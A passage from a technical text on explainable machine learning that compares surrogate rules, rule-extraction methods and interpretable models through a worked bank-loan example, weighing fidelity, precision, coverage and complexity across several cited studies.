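Suppose the bank uses one rule as its whole surrogate, flagging everyone the rule covers and clearing everyone else. Let *c* be the rule's coverage, *p* its rule precision and *q* the share of applicants the black box flags.

The surrogate disagrees with the black box about two groups. The rule covers some applicants whom the black box clears, and they make up *c*(1 − *p*) of the total. It also misses some whom the black box flags, and they make up *q* − *cp*. Subtracting both groups from 1 gives

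$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \big[c(1-p) + (q - cp)\big] = 1 - (c + q - 2cp)$$

The bank's black box flags 220 of 1,000 applicants, so *q* is 0.22. Suppose the bank has three nested rules, where each wider rule covers everyone the narrower one covers, plus more applicants.

| Rule | Applicants covered | Of these, flagged by the black box | Rule precision | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
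| Narrow | 150 | 144 | 96% | 6 + 76 = 82 | 91.8% |
| Middle | 200 | 176 | 88% | 24 + 44 = 68 | 93.2% |
| Wide | 300 | 204 | 68% | 96 + 16 = 112 | 88.8% |

The narrow rule is the most precise, but the middle one is the most faithful. With a precision threshold of 95%, Anchors would accept only the narrow rule.

To see why the scores diverge, suppose the bank widens a rule by adding a share *m* of all applicants, and the black box flags a fraction *s* of them. Each added applicant whom the black box flags removes a disagreement, and each one it clears creates a disagreement. The new precision is a weighted average of the old precision and *s*:

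$$\text{change in fidelity} = m(2s-1), \qquad \text{new precision} = \frac{cp + ms}{c+m}$$

Widening a rule raises fidelity if *s* is above one half and lowers precision if *s* is below *p*, so it does both when *s* lies between one half and *p*. Going from the narrow rule to the middle one adds 50 applicants, of whom the black box flags 32, or 64%. Fidelity therefore rises by 1.4 points and precision falls by 8 points. Going from the middle rule to the wide one adds 100 applicants, of whom the black box flags 28, so both scores fall.

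The fidelity formula can also be written as

$$\text{fidelity} = (1-q) + c\,(2p-1)$$

The first term is the fidelity of a surrogate that never flags anyone, which is 78% in this example. The second is the fidelity the rule adds. The earlier rule about debts and missed payments has the same 96% precision as the narrow rule here but covers only 50 applicants, so it adds 4.6 percentage points, for a fidelity of 82.6%, while the narrow rule adds 13.8.

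A rule for a common prediction can have much lower fidelity. The black box clears 78% of applicants, so a perfectly precise rule for clearing people that covers 10% of all applicants has a fidelity of only 32%.

A rule can have both high precision and high fidelity. One that covered all 220 flagged applicants and 11 others would have a precision of 95.2% and a fidelity of 98.9%, but a short rule that separates the two groups so well is hard to find. When no single short rule scores high on both measures, several rules together can. Four rules that each cover a different 50 applicants, 48 of them flagged, would together have a precision of 96% and a fidelity of 96.4%. They would score higher than the middle rule on both measures while covering the same number of people, but the explanation would be longer.

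### Comparisons with other rule methods

The formula also applies to a set of rules for one class if *c* and *p* describe the set as a whole. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* gives a real example of the conflict. Its method uses a logic solver to select a few rules from a tree ensemble. On the Adult data, the rules selected for a random forest had a precision and a fidelity of 0.87, both measured against the forest's predictions. RuleFit, which combines hundreds of rules in a weighted sum, had a lower precision (0.73) but a higher fidelity (0.94).

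Coverage explains the reversal. The solver's rules covered only 33% of the people for whom the forest predicted a high income, while RuleFit's covered 96%. The same conflict appeared on two of the other 13 data sets, those on cars and heart disease. On most of the rest, RuleFit matched or beat the solver's rules on both scores, but it used far more rules.

The paper also compares the solver's local rules with Anchors. The table gives averages for the Adult data and a set of Taiwanese credit records. The last column applies *c*(2*p* − 1) to those averages, so it only approximates what a typical rule adds to fidelity.

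| Data and black box | Method | Conditions | Rule precision | Coverage | Added fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, random forest | Anchors | 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Income, random forest | Solver | 6.4 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Income, LightGBM | Anchors | 93.6 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Income, LightGBM | Solver | 4.9 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Credit, random forest | Anchors | 1.6 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
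| Credit, random forest | Solver | 7.5 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Credit, LightGBM | Anchors | 142.0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Credit, LightGBM | Solver | 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

With the random forests, Anchors found shorter rules that were more precise and covered more people, so a better search can improve both precision and coverage. With LightGBM, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors, the rules became extremely long and covered almost nobody. The researchers suggest that Anchors had to keep adding conditions to meet the precision threshold.

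The perfect precision of these long anchors means little. The researchers drew 100 cases for each round of testing, so an anchor with a coverage of 0.01 may have covered only the case it explained, which would automatically make its precision 100%. The solver's wide rule for income is also less impressive than it looks, because about three-quarters of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, and even a rule with no conditions would be fairly precise for them.

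The paper's third method, PyXAI, uses the structure of the trees to find conditions that logically guarantee the prediction. For the random forest on the income data, these rules averaged 18.8 conditions and covered 3% of cases, compared with 36% for Anchors. Allowing a few exceptions can evidently increase coverage substantially.

### Faster search

Anchors can be slow because each estimate of precision requires many queries to the black box. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) speeds it up by reusing rules from earlier searches. From each full search, it stores an unfinished rule that has reached about 80% precision and still covers many cases. For a new case, it retrieves the rule from the most similar stored case and replaces each condition with the nearest equivalent in the new one. In a film review, for example, "contains *best*" might become "contains *nice*". The method then adds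 conditions until the rule reaches 95% precision.

The speedup was largest for Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The average time per explanation fell from 513 seconds to 59. For the other models in the main experiment, which included random forests and an image classifier, the method was 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as Anchors.

For Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, and the average rule grew from 4.3 conditions to 5.4. Yu and colleagues describe these changes as slight, but they had tuned the method to keep the average loss of coverage below 10% and the average growth in length below 25%. In a test with another language model, Gemma 2, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13 on one set of reviews. At a precision of 95%, that reduces a rule's contribution to fidelity from about 15 points to 12, a loss that would not show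 up in the precision score.

Yu and colleagues also report setting *δ* to 0.6. By their definition, this guarantees only a 40% probability of meeting the precision threshold, so the speed comparison uses a much weaker guarantee than the original experiments did.

### Combining local rules into a global explanation

The simplest way to combine anchors is to pick a few that cover different cases. In the experiment on repeat offending, a single anchor for the boosted trees covered 4.8% of cases on average, but ten well-chosen anchors covered about half. In *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a forerunner of the Anchors paper, just two rules covered 65% of the income data and 81% of a set of hospital records with high precision. Those models evidently behaved simply on most cases, but others may not.

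Anchors with different predictions can overlap, so the same applicant may meet one rule that predicts default and another that predicts repayment. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely because each rule has high precision, but if it happens they recommend warning the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) builds global rules from explanations that rank features, such as those from LIME and SHAP. For each class, it finds groups of features that are often important together. It draws the smallest box (a range of values for each feature) around the cases that share such a group, and divides the box if it contains too many cases from other classes. It then picks a small set of boxes that covers the cases in the class.

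CFIRE was tested on 14 data sets, with 50 neural networks for each. With no limit on its number of rules, Anchors had higher precision and F1 than CFIRE on eight data sets, but used up to three times as many rules. CFIRE did better on five of the other six, with the same number of rules as Anchors or about half as many. Results varied enough between networks that the two methods overlapped on half of the data sets, so neither has a clear lead.

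In one of Müller and colleagues' examples, a network predicts who will donate blood. CFIRE's two rules had a precision of 0.933 and an F1 of 0.835, while five anchors scored 0.893 on both. Müller and colleagues use F1 as a joint measure of errors and coverage, so CFIRE's rules were right more often where they applied but left out more cases. This may be partly because CFIRE's ranges always stop at the limits of the data, while an anchor's range can extend indefinitely.

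### Rules that are exact for a sample

Some newer methods replace the 95% threshold with a requirement that the rule have no exceptions in a given sample. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) introduced one called CovAXp. It compares the case being explained with every case in the sample that the black box puts in a different class, and lists the features on which each pair differs. It then chooses a set of features that includes at least one difference from each of those cases, so a rule that fixes these features to their values in the explained case excludes all of those cases. It also ensures that no feature in the rule is redundant.

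A small example in the paper has nine cases with five yes-or-no features. Anchors produces a rule with three conditions that covers three cases, but the black box puts one of them in the other class. CovAXp's rule has four conditions and no exceptions, but it covers only the case it explains. Used as a surrogate for the class, each rule agrees with the black box on seven of the nine cases. MinAXp, an exact method that looks for the shortest rule, finds one that covers two cases and agrees with the black box on eight.

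The paper compares five methods on random forests trained on 35 data sets. The averages below are over 322 explanations, because Anchors and another method, GreedyCF, ran out of time or memory on the rest. The third column gives the share of cases in the predicted class that a rule covers.

| Method | Rule precision | Share of the class covered | Fidelity | Conditions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
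| Anchors | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 4.2 | 62.0 |
| CovAXp | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| MinAXp | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| GreedyCF | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 4.5 | 19.6 |
| FastAXp | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.2 |

All four exact methods are more precise than Anchors but less faithful. Among the four, fidelity increases with coverage, as the formula implies when *p* is 1.

None of these fidelity scores is good. FastAXp's rules have no exceptions and cover at most 5% of cases on average, so its fidelity of 0.41 implies that the predicted class makes up 59% to 64% of the cases. A rule with no conditions, which assigns every case to that class, would have an average fidelity of about 0.6, higher than any of the five methods. Such a rule would explain nothing, which is a reason not to judge a single local rule by its fidelity as a surrogate for the whole model.

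A rule with no exceptions in a sample may still fail on new cases. If the bank finds a rule that covers 60 sampled applicants without an exception, it has some evidence that the rule will hold for others, but it has almost none if the rule covers only one. Even with 60 applicants, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the method chose the rule for having no exceptions.

Users of CovAXp can shorten its rules by allowing some exceptions. When Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues required rules to exclude only 96% of the cases in other classes, the rules were shorter than those from Anchors on 30 of 34 data sets. But this requirement is much looser than requiring 96% precision. The bank's black box clears 780 applicants, so a rule for flagged applicants could cover 31 of them (4%) and still meet the requirement. If that rule also covered 50 flagged applicants, its precision would be only 62%.

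### Rules that cover almost nobody

A rule can easily be precise if it covers very few people. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a rule so specific that only the explained case meets it is perfectly precise but useless. Their later paper gives an example that comes close. A black-box model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, race, occupation and country. The anchor showed little except that the prediction was near the boundary between the two classes. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases.

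Their main reply is that a rule's conditions show where it applies, so a reader knows when to make no prediction. LIME's weights don't show where they apply. In a review that contains "not bad", LIME may give "not" a positive weight, which a reader could wrongly apply to "not good".

Their experiments partly support this reply. A simulated user who applied LIME's explanations to every case predicted the black box's output correctly only 66% to 81% of the time. When the researchers restricted LIME to cases where it was as precise as Anchors, it covered more cases than Anchors in five of the nine comparisons. But they could identify those cases only by looking at the test results, which a real user couldn't do.

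They also asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what black boxes would do, and to answer "I don't know" if unsure. On the income data, students who had seen one anchor predicted 43% of cases and were always right. Those who had seen one LIME explanation predicted 89% of cases, and 68% of their predictions were right. After a second explanation, 87% of the anchor group's predictions were right, compared with 90% of the LIME group's. Across all the tasks, precision ranged from 58% to 98% with LIME but never fell below 87% with anchors. With so few students, the individual figures are uncertain, but the narrower range suggests anchors made overconfident predictions less common.

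A rule can be clear about which cases it covers and still cover cases it gets wrong. The earlier rule about high debts clearly applies to the 30 applicants who have a guarantor, but it predicts the wrong decision for all of them. Checking the rule on real applicants first, as Dasgupta and colleagues advise for explanation methods in general, would reveal the error.

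## How simplicity limits fidelity

Unlike a single rule, a surrogate for the whole black box has to cover every applicant and still be short enough to read, which limits it to simple patterns. If the black box flags applicants for dozens of combinations of debts, income and payment history, a tree with eight leaves (end points, each with one prediction) can't reproduce them all.

### Weighing disagreement against size

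One common way to build a surrogate is to minimise its disagreement with the black box plus a penalty for size:

$$\min_{g}\;\big(1-\text{fidelity}(g,f)\big)+\mu\,\Omega(g)$$

Here Ω(*g*) is the surrogate's complexity, and *μ* is how much fidelity the designer will give up to reduce that complexity by one unit. The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists several choices for Ω, including the depth of a tree, the number of rules and the number of features or concepts used. For a linear model, the usual choice is the number of non-zero coefficients. In *LIMETREE*, Sokol and Flach (2020) measure a tree's complexity by its depth or its number of leaves, depending on the explanation they want from it.

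Suppose the bank searches for the most faithful tree of each size and finds the following:

| Leaves | Fidelity | Points gained per extra leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | – |
| 4 | 90% | 4.0 |
| 8 | 94% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 96% | 0.25 |
| 64 | 98% | 0.04 |

These trees lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which improving one score worsens the other. If *μ* is 0.5 percentage points per leaf, the bank should choose eight leaves, because going from four to eight gains more than that per leaf and going from eight to 16 gains less. If *μ* is 0.1 points per leaf, it should choose 16.

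Alternatively, the bank can cap the number of leaves and maximise fidelity, or set a minimum fidelity and look for the smallest tree that reaches it. With a cap, the bank can find trees that it would never select with a penalty. Suppose the best tree with 12 leaves has a fidelity of 94.5%. Going from eight leaves to 12 gains only 0.125 percentage points per leaf, while going from 12 to 16 gains 0.375. Any *μ* low enough to justify the first step also justifies the second, so a bank using the penalty would never choose the 12-leaf tree. A bank with room for only 12 leaves on a page should therefore use a cap.

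The best large tree is always at least as faithful as the best small one on the cases used for fitting, because a large tree can make the same predictions as a small one. This may not hold for new applicants.

### Explaining a smaller region

A designer can get a better frontier by requiring the surrogate to match the black box in only part of the population. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) treats the size of that region as a third quantity alongside fidelity and complexity. The paper calls this quantity coverage but measures it as a distance, the radius of a circle (or its equivalent with more features) around the case being explained. A user can fix one of the three quantities and study how the other two vary. For example, the bank could allow a linear model four terms and look for the largest radius at which its fidelity stays above 95%.

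In one experiment, the black box was a neural network that separated points arranged in two interlocking half-moons. For each of several radii, Poyiadzi and colleagues sampled 2,000 points inside a circle, labelled them with the network and fitted a logistic regression as the surrogate. As the circle shrank, the surrogate matched the network better, until its fidelity and coefficients nearly stopped changing. But the first feature's coefficient was positive in the widest circle and negative in the narrower ones. Someone who wanted to know whether a higher value of that feature made the prediction more likely would get opposite answers, depending on the radius.

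They also fitted decision trees, with no limit on size, to a different network. The trees had good fidelity at every radius and became smaller as the region shrank. On a diabetes data set, linear surrogates in smaller regions tended to be more faithful while using fewer coefficients. These are small demonstrations, and the paper's diagram of the frontier moving outwards is only an illustration.

Narrowing the region helps on average, but fidelity may still be low in the region a user cares about. Suppose a tree matches the black box on 94% of a bank's 1,000 applicants, with 80% on the 200 close calls and 97.5% on the other 800. If the bank fits a new tree of the same size to each group, neither tree can do worse on its group than the original did, so average fidelity can't fall. But the tree for the close calls might reach only 88%, below the original tree's 94% overall. Applicants who ask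 for an explanation may often be close calls.

Several local models together can cover a wider region than one can. *ExplainReduce* (2025) selects a few local explanations from a large collection and uses them together as a global explanation. On most of its data sets, about five local models were enough to match or beat the fidelity of the full collection. But the reader still has to learn five models and know which one applies to each case.

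### Copying a network exactly

At one end of the frontier is a surrogate that agrees with the black box on every input. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, extract such surrogates from small neural networks. Their method handles ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Every input has to be a category, so a number such as income must first be divided into ranges. The method has three steps:

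1. For each neuron in the first layer, it lists the combinations of input values that make the neuron's sum positive and those that make its output zero. Under each combination, the output is a linear function of the inputs.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, it combines the lists of the neurons that feed into it and discards contradictory combinations. It then works out when this neuron's sum is positive.
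3. It repeats this up to the output, which leaves a list of rules for when the network predicts the positive class.

Lal and Mithal give the example of a network that uses colour and size to predict whether a tomato is ripe. The network reduces to two rules: red, medium tomatoes are ripe, and red, big tomatoes are ripe.

The full list always gives the same output as the network, so it is equally accurate. To get a shorter list, Lal and Mithal dropped every rule that no training case satisfied. They tested both lists on four data sets, with networks that had only nine hidden neurons.

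| Data set | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of short list | Fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 85.4% | 85.1% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 64.7% | 65.4% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 96.2% | 94.2% | 53.8% |

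Even a tiny network can require thousands of rules. On the income data, the full list is about seven times as long as a list of the 1,793 distinct positive cases in the training data. This is partly because the method always processes the features in the same order, which splits some rules into several narrower ones. A shorter exact list may therefore exist.

The loss of fidelity depends more on which rules are removed than on how many. On the income data, Lal and Mithal dropped 96% of the rules and lost less than one point of fidelity, because most of the rules described combinations that rarely occur. On the cars data, they dropped only 10% and lost 5.5 points. This left the shortened list slightly less faithful than a tree fitted with a simple version of Trepan, which reached 95.1% fidelity.

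The last column matters most to an auditor looking for the network's mistakes. The list contains rules only for positive predictions, so cases covered by a missing rule get a negative prediction. This hides any false flags among those cases, as clearing flags did in the loan example. On the nursery and cars data, the short lists reproduced only about half of the network's errors, despite an overall fidelity of more than 94%. The published percentages are consistent with totals of 32 and 13 errors, so "about half" is a rough estimate.

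Other exact methods shrink a tree ensemble without changing any of its predictions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes one that reweights the trees and drops unneeded ones. It searches for an input on which the smaller ensemble disagrees with the original, adds a constraint that rules out the disagreement, and recomputes the weights, repeating these steps until no such input exists. Later versions can compress the ensemble further because they require agreement only on realistic inputs, or only on realistic inputs where the original ensemble is confident.

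Sokol and Flach build exact local surrogates for image classifiers. They divide an image into *d* segments and describe each variation by which segments are visible. There are 2<sup>*d*</sup> combinations, so a tree with that many leaves (256 for eight segments) can store the black box's output for each one. On three image datasets, these complete trees had no error, while LIME's linear models had an average squared error of 0.033 to 0.073 for the most likely class. On tabular data, even the complete trees had some error, because one combination of the simplified features can represent many different cases.

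### Training a black box that is easier to copy

If no short surrogate is faithful enough, the bank can train a different black box. Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, do this with two penalties in the network's training objective:

$$\min_{W}\;\sum_{i} E\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)+\lambda_1\sum_{l}\lVert W_l\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_{l}\lVert W_l^{\top}W_l-I\rVert_1$$

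*E* is the prediction error, *W<sub>l</sub>* contains the weights in layer *l*, *I* is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries. A decision tree usually tests one feature at a time, so it has trouble copying a neuron that mixes many features. The first penalty pushes most weights towards zero, which leaves each neuron with few inputs. The second makes different neurons more likely to use different inputs, so the network as a whole still uses many features.

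Wu and colleagues had earlier penalised the average path length, the average number of tests a case goes through in a tree fitted to the network. Standard training can't minimise this number directly, so they trained a second network to estimate it. Schaaf and colleagues could get satisfactory results from this method on only three of their eight data sets, and it took about 30 to 70 times as long as their own method. On one of the three, an artificial problem with two features, Wu's method was the only one that produced both small trees and accurate predictions.

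Schaaf and colleagues trained networks with many penalty strengths. For each data set, they picked the network with the shortest tree among those that predicted as well as a network without penalties. They measured fidelity on five random splits of the data. The two penalties raised fidelity from 81% to 92% on hospital readmissions, from 89% to 94% on survival of the Titanic, and from 86% to 90% on diabetes diagnoses. On the other five data sets, fidelity changed by −1 to +3 points. Because of how they selected the networks, the penalties should have reduced the black box's predictive performance only a little.

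Stronger penalties made the trees both shorter and more faithful. On the income data, the average path length fell from 39 tests to 1.7, and fidelity rose from 95% to 100% after rounding. These results are compatible with the frontier because each tree copies a different network. A network can also become easier to copy by becoming less accurate. A black box that cleared every loan applicant would be 80% accurate, and a tree with one leaf would copy it perfectly. Gains in fidelity from this kind of training therefore mean little without the network's accuracy, which Schaaf and colleagues don't give for this comparison.

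Strong penalties can also make the explanation depend more on chance. When Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks on the Titanic data from different random starting weights, all ten trees agreed on only 70% of test cases at the strongest penalty, compared with 100% at the two weaker ones.

Another option is to train the black box and its surrogate together, with a weighted loss:

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{pred}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{dis}},\qquad L_{\text{dis}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2$$

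*L*<sub>pred</sub> is the black box's prediction error, and *L*<sub>dis</sub> measures its disagreement with the surrogate. In the simplest version, the designer fixes *α* in advance. Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025), in *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, instead recalculate it at every training step:

$$\alpha^{*}=\arg\min_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\big\lVert \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{pred}}+(1-\alpha)\,\nabla L_{\text{dis}}\big\rVert^2$$

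The two gradients show how each loss changes with the black box's parameters. If the weighted sum of the gradients isn't zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction reduces both losses. If it is zero, no small step is guaranteed to reduce both, and training stops. The method finds one compromise, but the designer can't use it to choose how much accuracy to give up.

They tested the method on four data sets, with neural networks as black boxes and linear models as surrogates. The table gives each black box's predictive score, with its disagreement with its surrogate in brackets. Higher is better for F1, and lower is better for squared error and disagreement.

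| Data set and score | Linear model only | Network trained alone | Joint, equal weights | Joint, recalculated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, F1 | 0.72 | 0.78 (0.08) | 0.77 (0.01) | 0.77 (0.00001) |
| MAGIC, F1 | 0.78 | 0.86 (0.11) | 0.80 (0.04) | 0.82 (0.00003) |
| House prices, squared error | 0.43 | 0.23 (0.31) | 0.30 (0.03) | 0.27 (0.014) |
| Power, squared error | 0.08 | 0.05 (0.02) | 0.06 (0.015) | 0.06 (0.0009) |

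Recalculating the weights gave less disagreement than equal weights on every data set, and the black box predicted at least as well. Charalampakos and colleagues also tried nine fixed weights on two of the data sets. To get similarly low disagreement, they had to weight it so heavily that the black box became much less accurate.

The abstract reports a loss of accuracy of less than 3%, but on MAGIC the F1 score fell by four points. The reason to use a black box is its lead over a plain linear model, so it is useful to compare the loss with that lead. Joint training reduced the lead by about a sixth on the income data, a fifth on house prices, a third on the power data and half on MAGIC.

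The smallest disagreement figures are hard to trust. The paper reports 0.000012 ± 0.004 for income. Squared differences can't be negative, so if the ±0.004 is a standard deviation over repeated runs, it would require more than 100,000 runs. The improvement is probably still real, because even a disagreement of 0.004 would be 95% below the 0.08 for separate training.

If the figures are right, the network's output on MAGIC would typically differ from the linear surrogate's by only about 0.005. Unless many cases are very close to the threshold, the surrogate would make nearly the same decisions and get nearly the same F1 score, so the network may no longer be needed.

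One of the paper's variants may suit a bank that can't accept any loss of accuracy. It starts with a fully trained network and trains a copy together with the surrogate, adding a penalty if the copy's predictions move away from the original's. Disagreement fell from 0.31 to 0.08 on house prices and from 0.08 to 0.01 on the income data, with no reported loss of predictive performance on any of the four data sets. But the scores and their spreads are identical to those of the original networks, so they may belong to the originals rather than the copies.

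With any of these methods, the explanation describes the new black box, so it can't explain why the old one turned an applicant down. For future decisions, the bank has to weigh the loss in accuracy against the gain in fidelity. If the new black box is 89% accurate instead of 90%, and its surrogate's fidelity is 98% instead of 94%, then for every 1,000 applicants, the bank makes ten more wrong decisions and 40 more applicants get an explanation that matches their decision.

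### Smoothing an explanation or smoothing the network

Simplicity can also cost faithfulness when the explanation is a picture. A gradient-based explanation shows how much the network's output would change with a small change in each pixel. For ReLU networks, these maps tend to look grainy, so a method called SmoothGrad averages the maps for many slightly noisy copies of the image. The average is the exact gradient of a different function:

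$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, so the user sees an explanation of an implicit surrogate for the original. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba et al., 2025) defines the explanation gap as the squared difference between the network's gradient and the surrogate's, summed over the data.

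This gap can be large even when the outputs nearly match. Suppose two functions of one input differ only by 0.001 sin(1000*x*). Their outputs never differ by more than 0.001, but their slopes differ by up to 1.

Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the complexity of a map by its expected frequency, which is higher when the map has more fine detail. The surrogate is usually implicit, so they can't calculate the gap directly. They estimate it as the difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient map and the smoothed one. The table shows some of their results for two networks trained on a small set of photographs, one with ordinary ReLU neurons and the other with a version of ReLU that has its sharp corner rounded off.

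| Method | ReLU network: complexity, gap | Smoothed network: complexity, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390, 0 | 0.202, 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286, 0.104 | 0.196, 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293, 0.097 | 0.177, 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396, 0.007 | 0.205, 0.003 |

In the ReLU column, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM appear to trade faithfulness for simplicity because of how the gap is estimated. The estimate treats the drop in complexity as the gap, so the complexity and the gap must add up to 0.390 for every method that simplifies the map. The estimate can also miss serious errors because it depends only on how much fine detail a map has. A map that highlighted the wrong side of the photograph could have a gap of zero.

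The comparison between the two networks is more informative. Plain gradients from the smoothed network are simpler than any of the ReLU network's maps, and they have no gap because they are the network's own gradients. As with the penalties for small trees, changing the black box gave a simpler explanation without a separate surrogate. Smoothed networks learn more slowly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy for each data set. This makes the comparison of maps fairer, but it leaves unclear how smoothing affects accuracy, because it doesn't show how accurate either network would have become with more training.

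### Whether a smaller explanation is easier to understand

All these results depend on the choice of complexity measure. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* calls simplicity a practical proxy for transparency and notes that researchers do not all agree on what makes a model interpretable.

Different measures of complexity can rank the same trees differently. Suppose two trees each have eight leaves. The balanced one puts every applicant through three tests. The other is a chain that clears 78% of applicants at the first test and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining seven leaves. The chain is more complex by depth, since it is seven tests deep, but its average path is about 1.8 tests, compared with 3 for the balanced tree. A bank that penalised depth would choose the balanced tree, although the chain would give most applicants a shorter explanation.

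The smallest tree can also be too simple to be useful. Schaaf and colleagues compared two trees from networks that separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. One tree tested only whether the mushroom had no odour and revealed almost nothing else about its network. The other had an average path length of 6.1 and showed which combinations of features led to each prediction. Schaaf and colleagues judged the second tree more informative, but this was their own reading, and they recommend user studies to test it.

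Sokol and Flach argue that the size of a surrogate tree often doesn't matter, because people rarely need to read the whole tree. For example, someone might ask which parts of a photograph would have to be hidden for the classifier to change its prediction. Software can find the answer in a tree with 256 leaves and show it as one picture with a few segments blacked out. A larger tree may also provide more such answers. The argument is weaker for tables of data, where a long path is a long list of conditions and there is no picture to replace it. It also doesn't apply to an auditor who wants to understand the black box's overall behaviour.

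Evidence from users is limited. In Ribeiro and colleagues' test, a second LIME explanation made students' predictions on the income data more accurate, so the extra material didn't confuse them. But the two explanations were short and covered different cases, and one long explanation may be harder to read.

Until there is better evidence, the bank can at least count the conditions each reader will see. An applicant's rejection letter includes only the conditions that apply to that applicant, so a deep or wide tree may be acceptable if most paths are short. An auditor has to check every rule and therefore sees all the conditions in the tree, so a surrogate that is simple enough for the applicant can still be too complex for the auditor.

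## When an interpretable model can replace the black box

If the bank replaces its black box with a small decision tree, it no longer needs a surrogate. The tree makes each decision, so an applicant can follow her own path through it and see exactly how the bank reached its answer. The explanation always matches the decision, so fidelity is no longer a concern. By Zhou's distinction between replacing and explaining, the bank only has to weigh accuracy against simplicity.

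Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes this choice as

$$\min_{g}\;\big(1-\text{accuracy}(g)\big)+\lambda\,\text{size}(g)$$

This is the size penalty for surrogates from the previous section, with accuracy in place of fidelity and *λ* in place of *μ*.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should stop using explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions such as parole. Her main argument has three premises:

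1. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, because people could use the explanation instead.
2. An explanation that matches it imperfectly is wrong about some cases. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and people can't trust it.
3. Accurate interpretable models often exist, especially for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or debts.

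If all three hold, an organisation that explains a black box accepts some wrong explanations and often gets no better predictions in return.

She also cites COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of the forms contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% for a model with three inputs. A simple model can therefore do better in practice than a complex one with the same accuracy on clean test data.

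### Perfect copies that nobody can read

The first premise holds only if the copy is short enough to read. The exact rule list that Lal and Mithal extracted from a small network for the income data had 12,802 rules. Someone could replace the network with this list and still not understand how it reaches its decisions. Rudin writes that if an explanation were completely faithful, the original model would be interpretable, but that doesn't follow when the explanation is this long.

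An appendix to her paper contains a partial answer. Suppose a model refuses a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as "a recent missed payment and a high share of overdue accounts". A refused applicant needs to see only one condition that applies to her, because any one is enough for a refusal. As with a large surrogate tree, this works for applicants but not for auditors, and only if the bank doesn't have to justify its approvals.

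Replacement models can have the same problem. Crook and colleagues point out that Rudin treats certain types of model, such as decision trees, as explainable, but a tree may not stay explainable if it grows arbitrarily large. Replacing a network with a tree of 5,000 leaves would help the bank very little.

An explanation can also be exactly right about one decision without copying the whole black box. The bank could tell an applicant that the black box would have approved her if she had owed €1,000 less, and check this with a single query. Rudin's objection to such "counterfactual" explanations is fair, but it mostly concerns their usefulness rather than their truth. The bank doesn't know whether a particular applicant would find it easier to pay off debts or to earn more.

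### How much harm imperfect explanations do

The bank can run both the surrogate and the black box on every applicant and withhold the explanation when they disagree. With a surrogate that has 94% fidelity, 60 of the 1,000 applicants would get no explanation, and the other 940 would get one that at least matches their decision. A bad explanation also doesn't make the black box less accurate, because the bank measured its 90% accuracy against actual defaults, without using any explanation. So, as far as outputs go, Rudin's claim is too strong when she writes that if we can't know whether an explanation is correct, we can't know whether to trust it or the black box.

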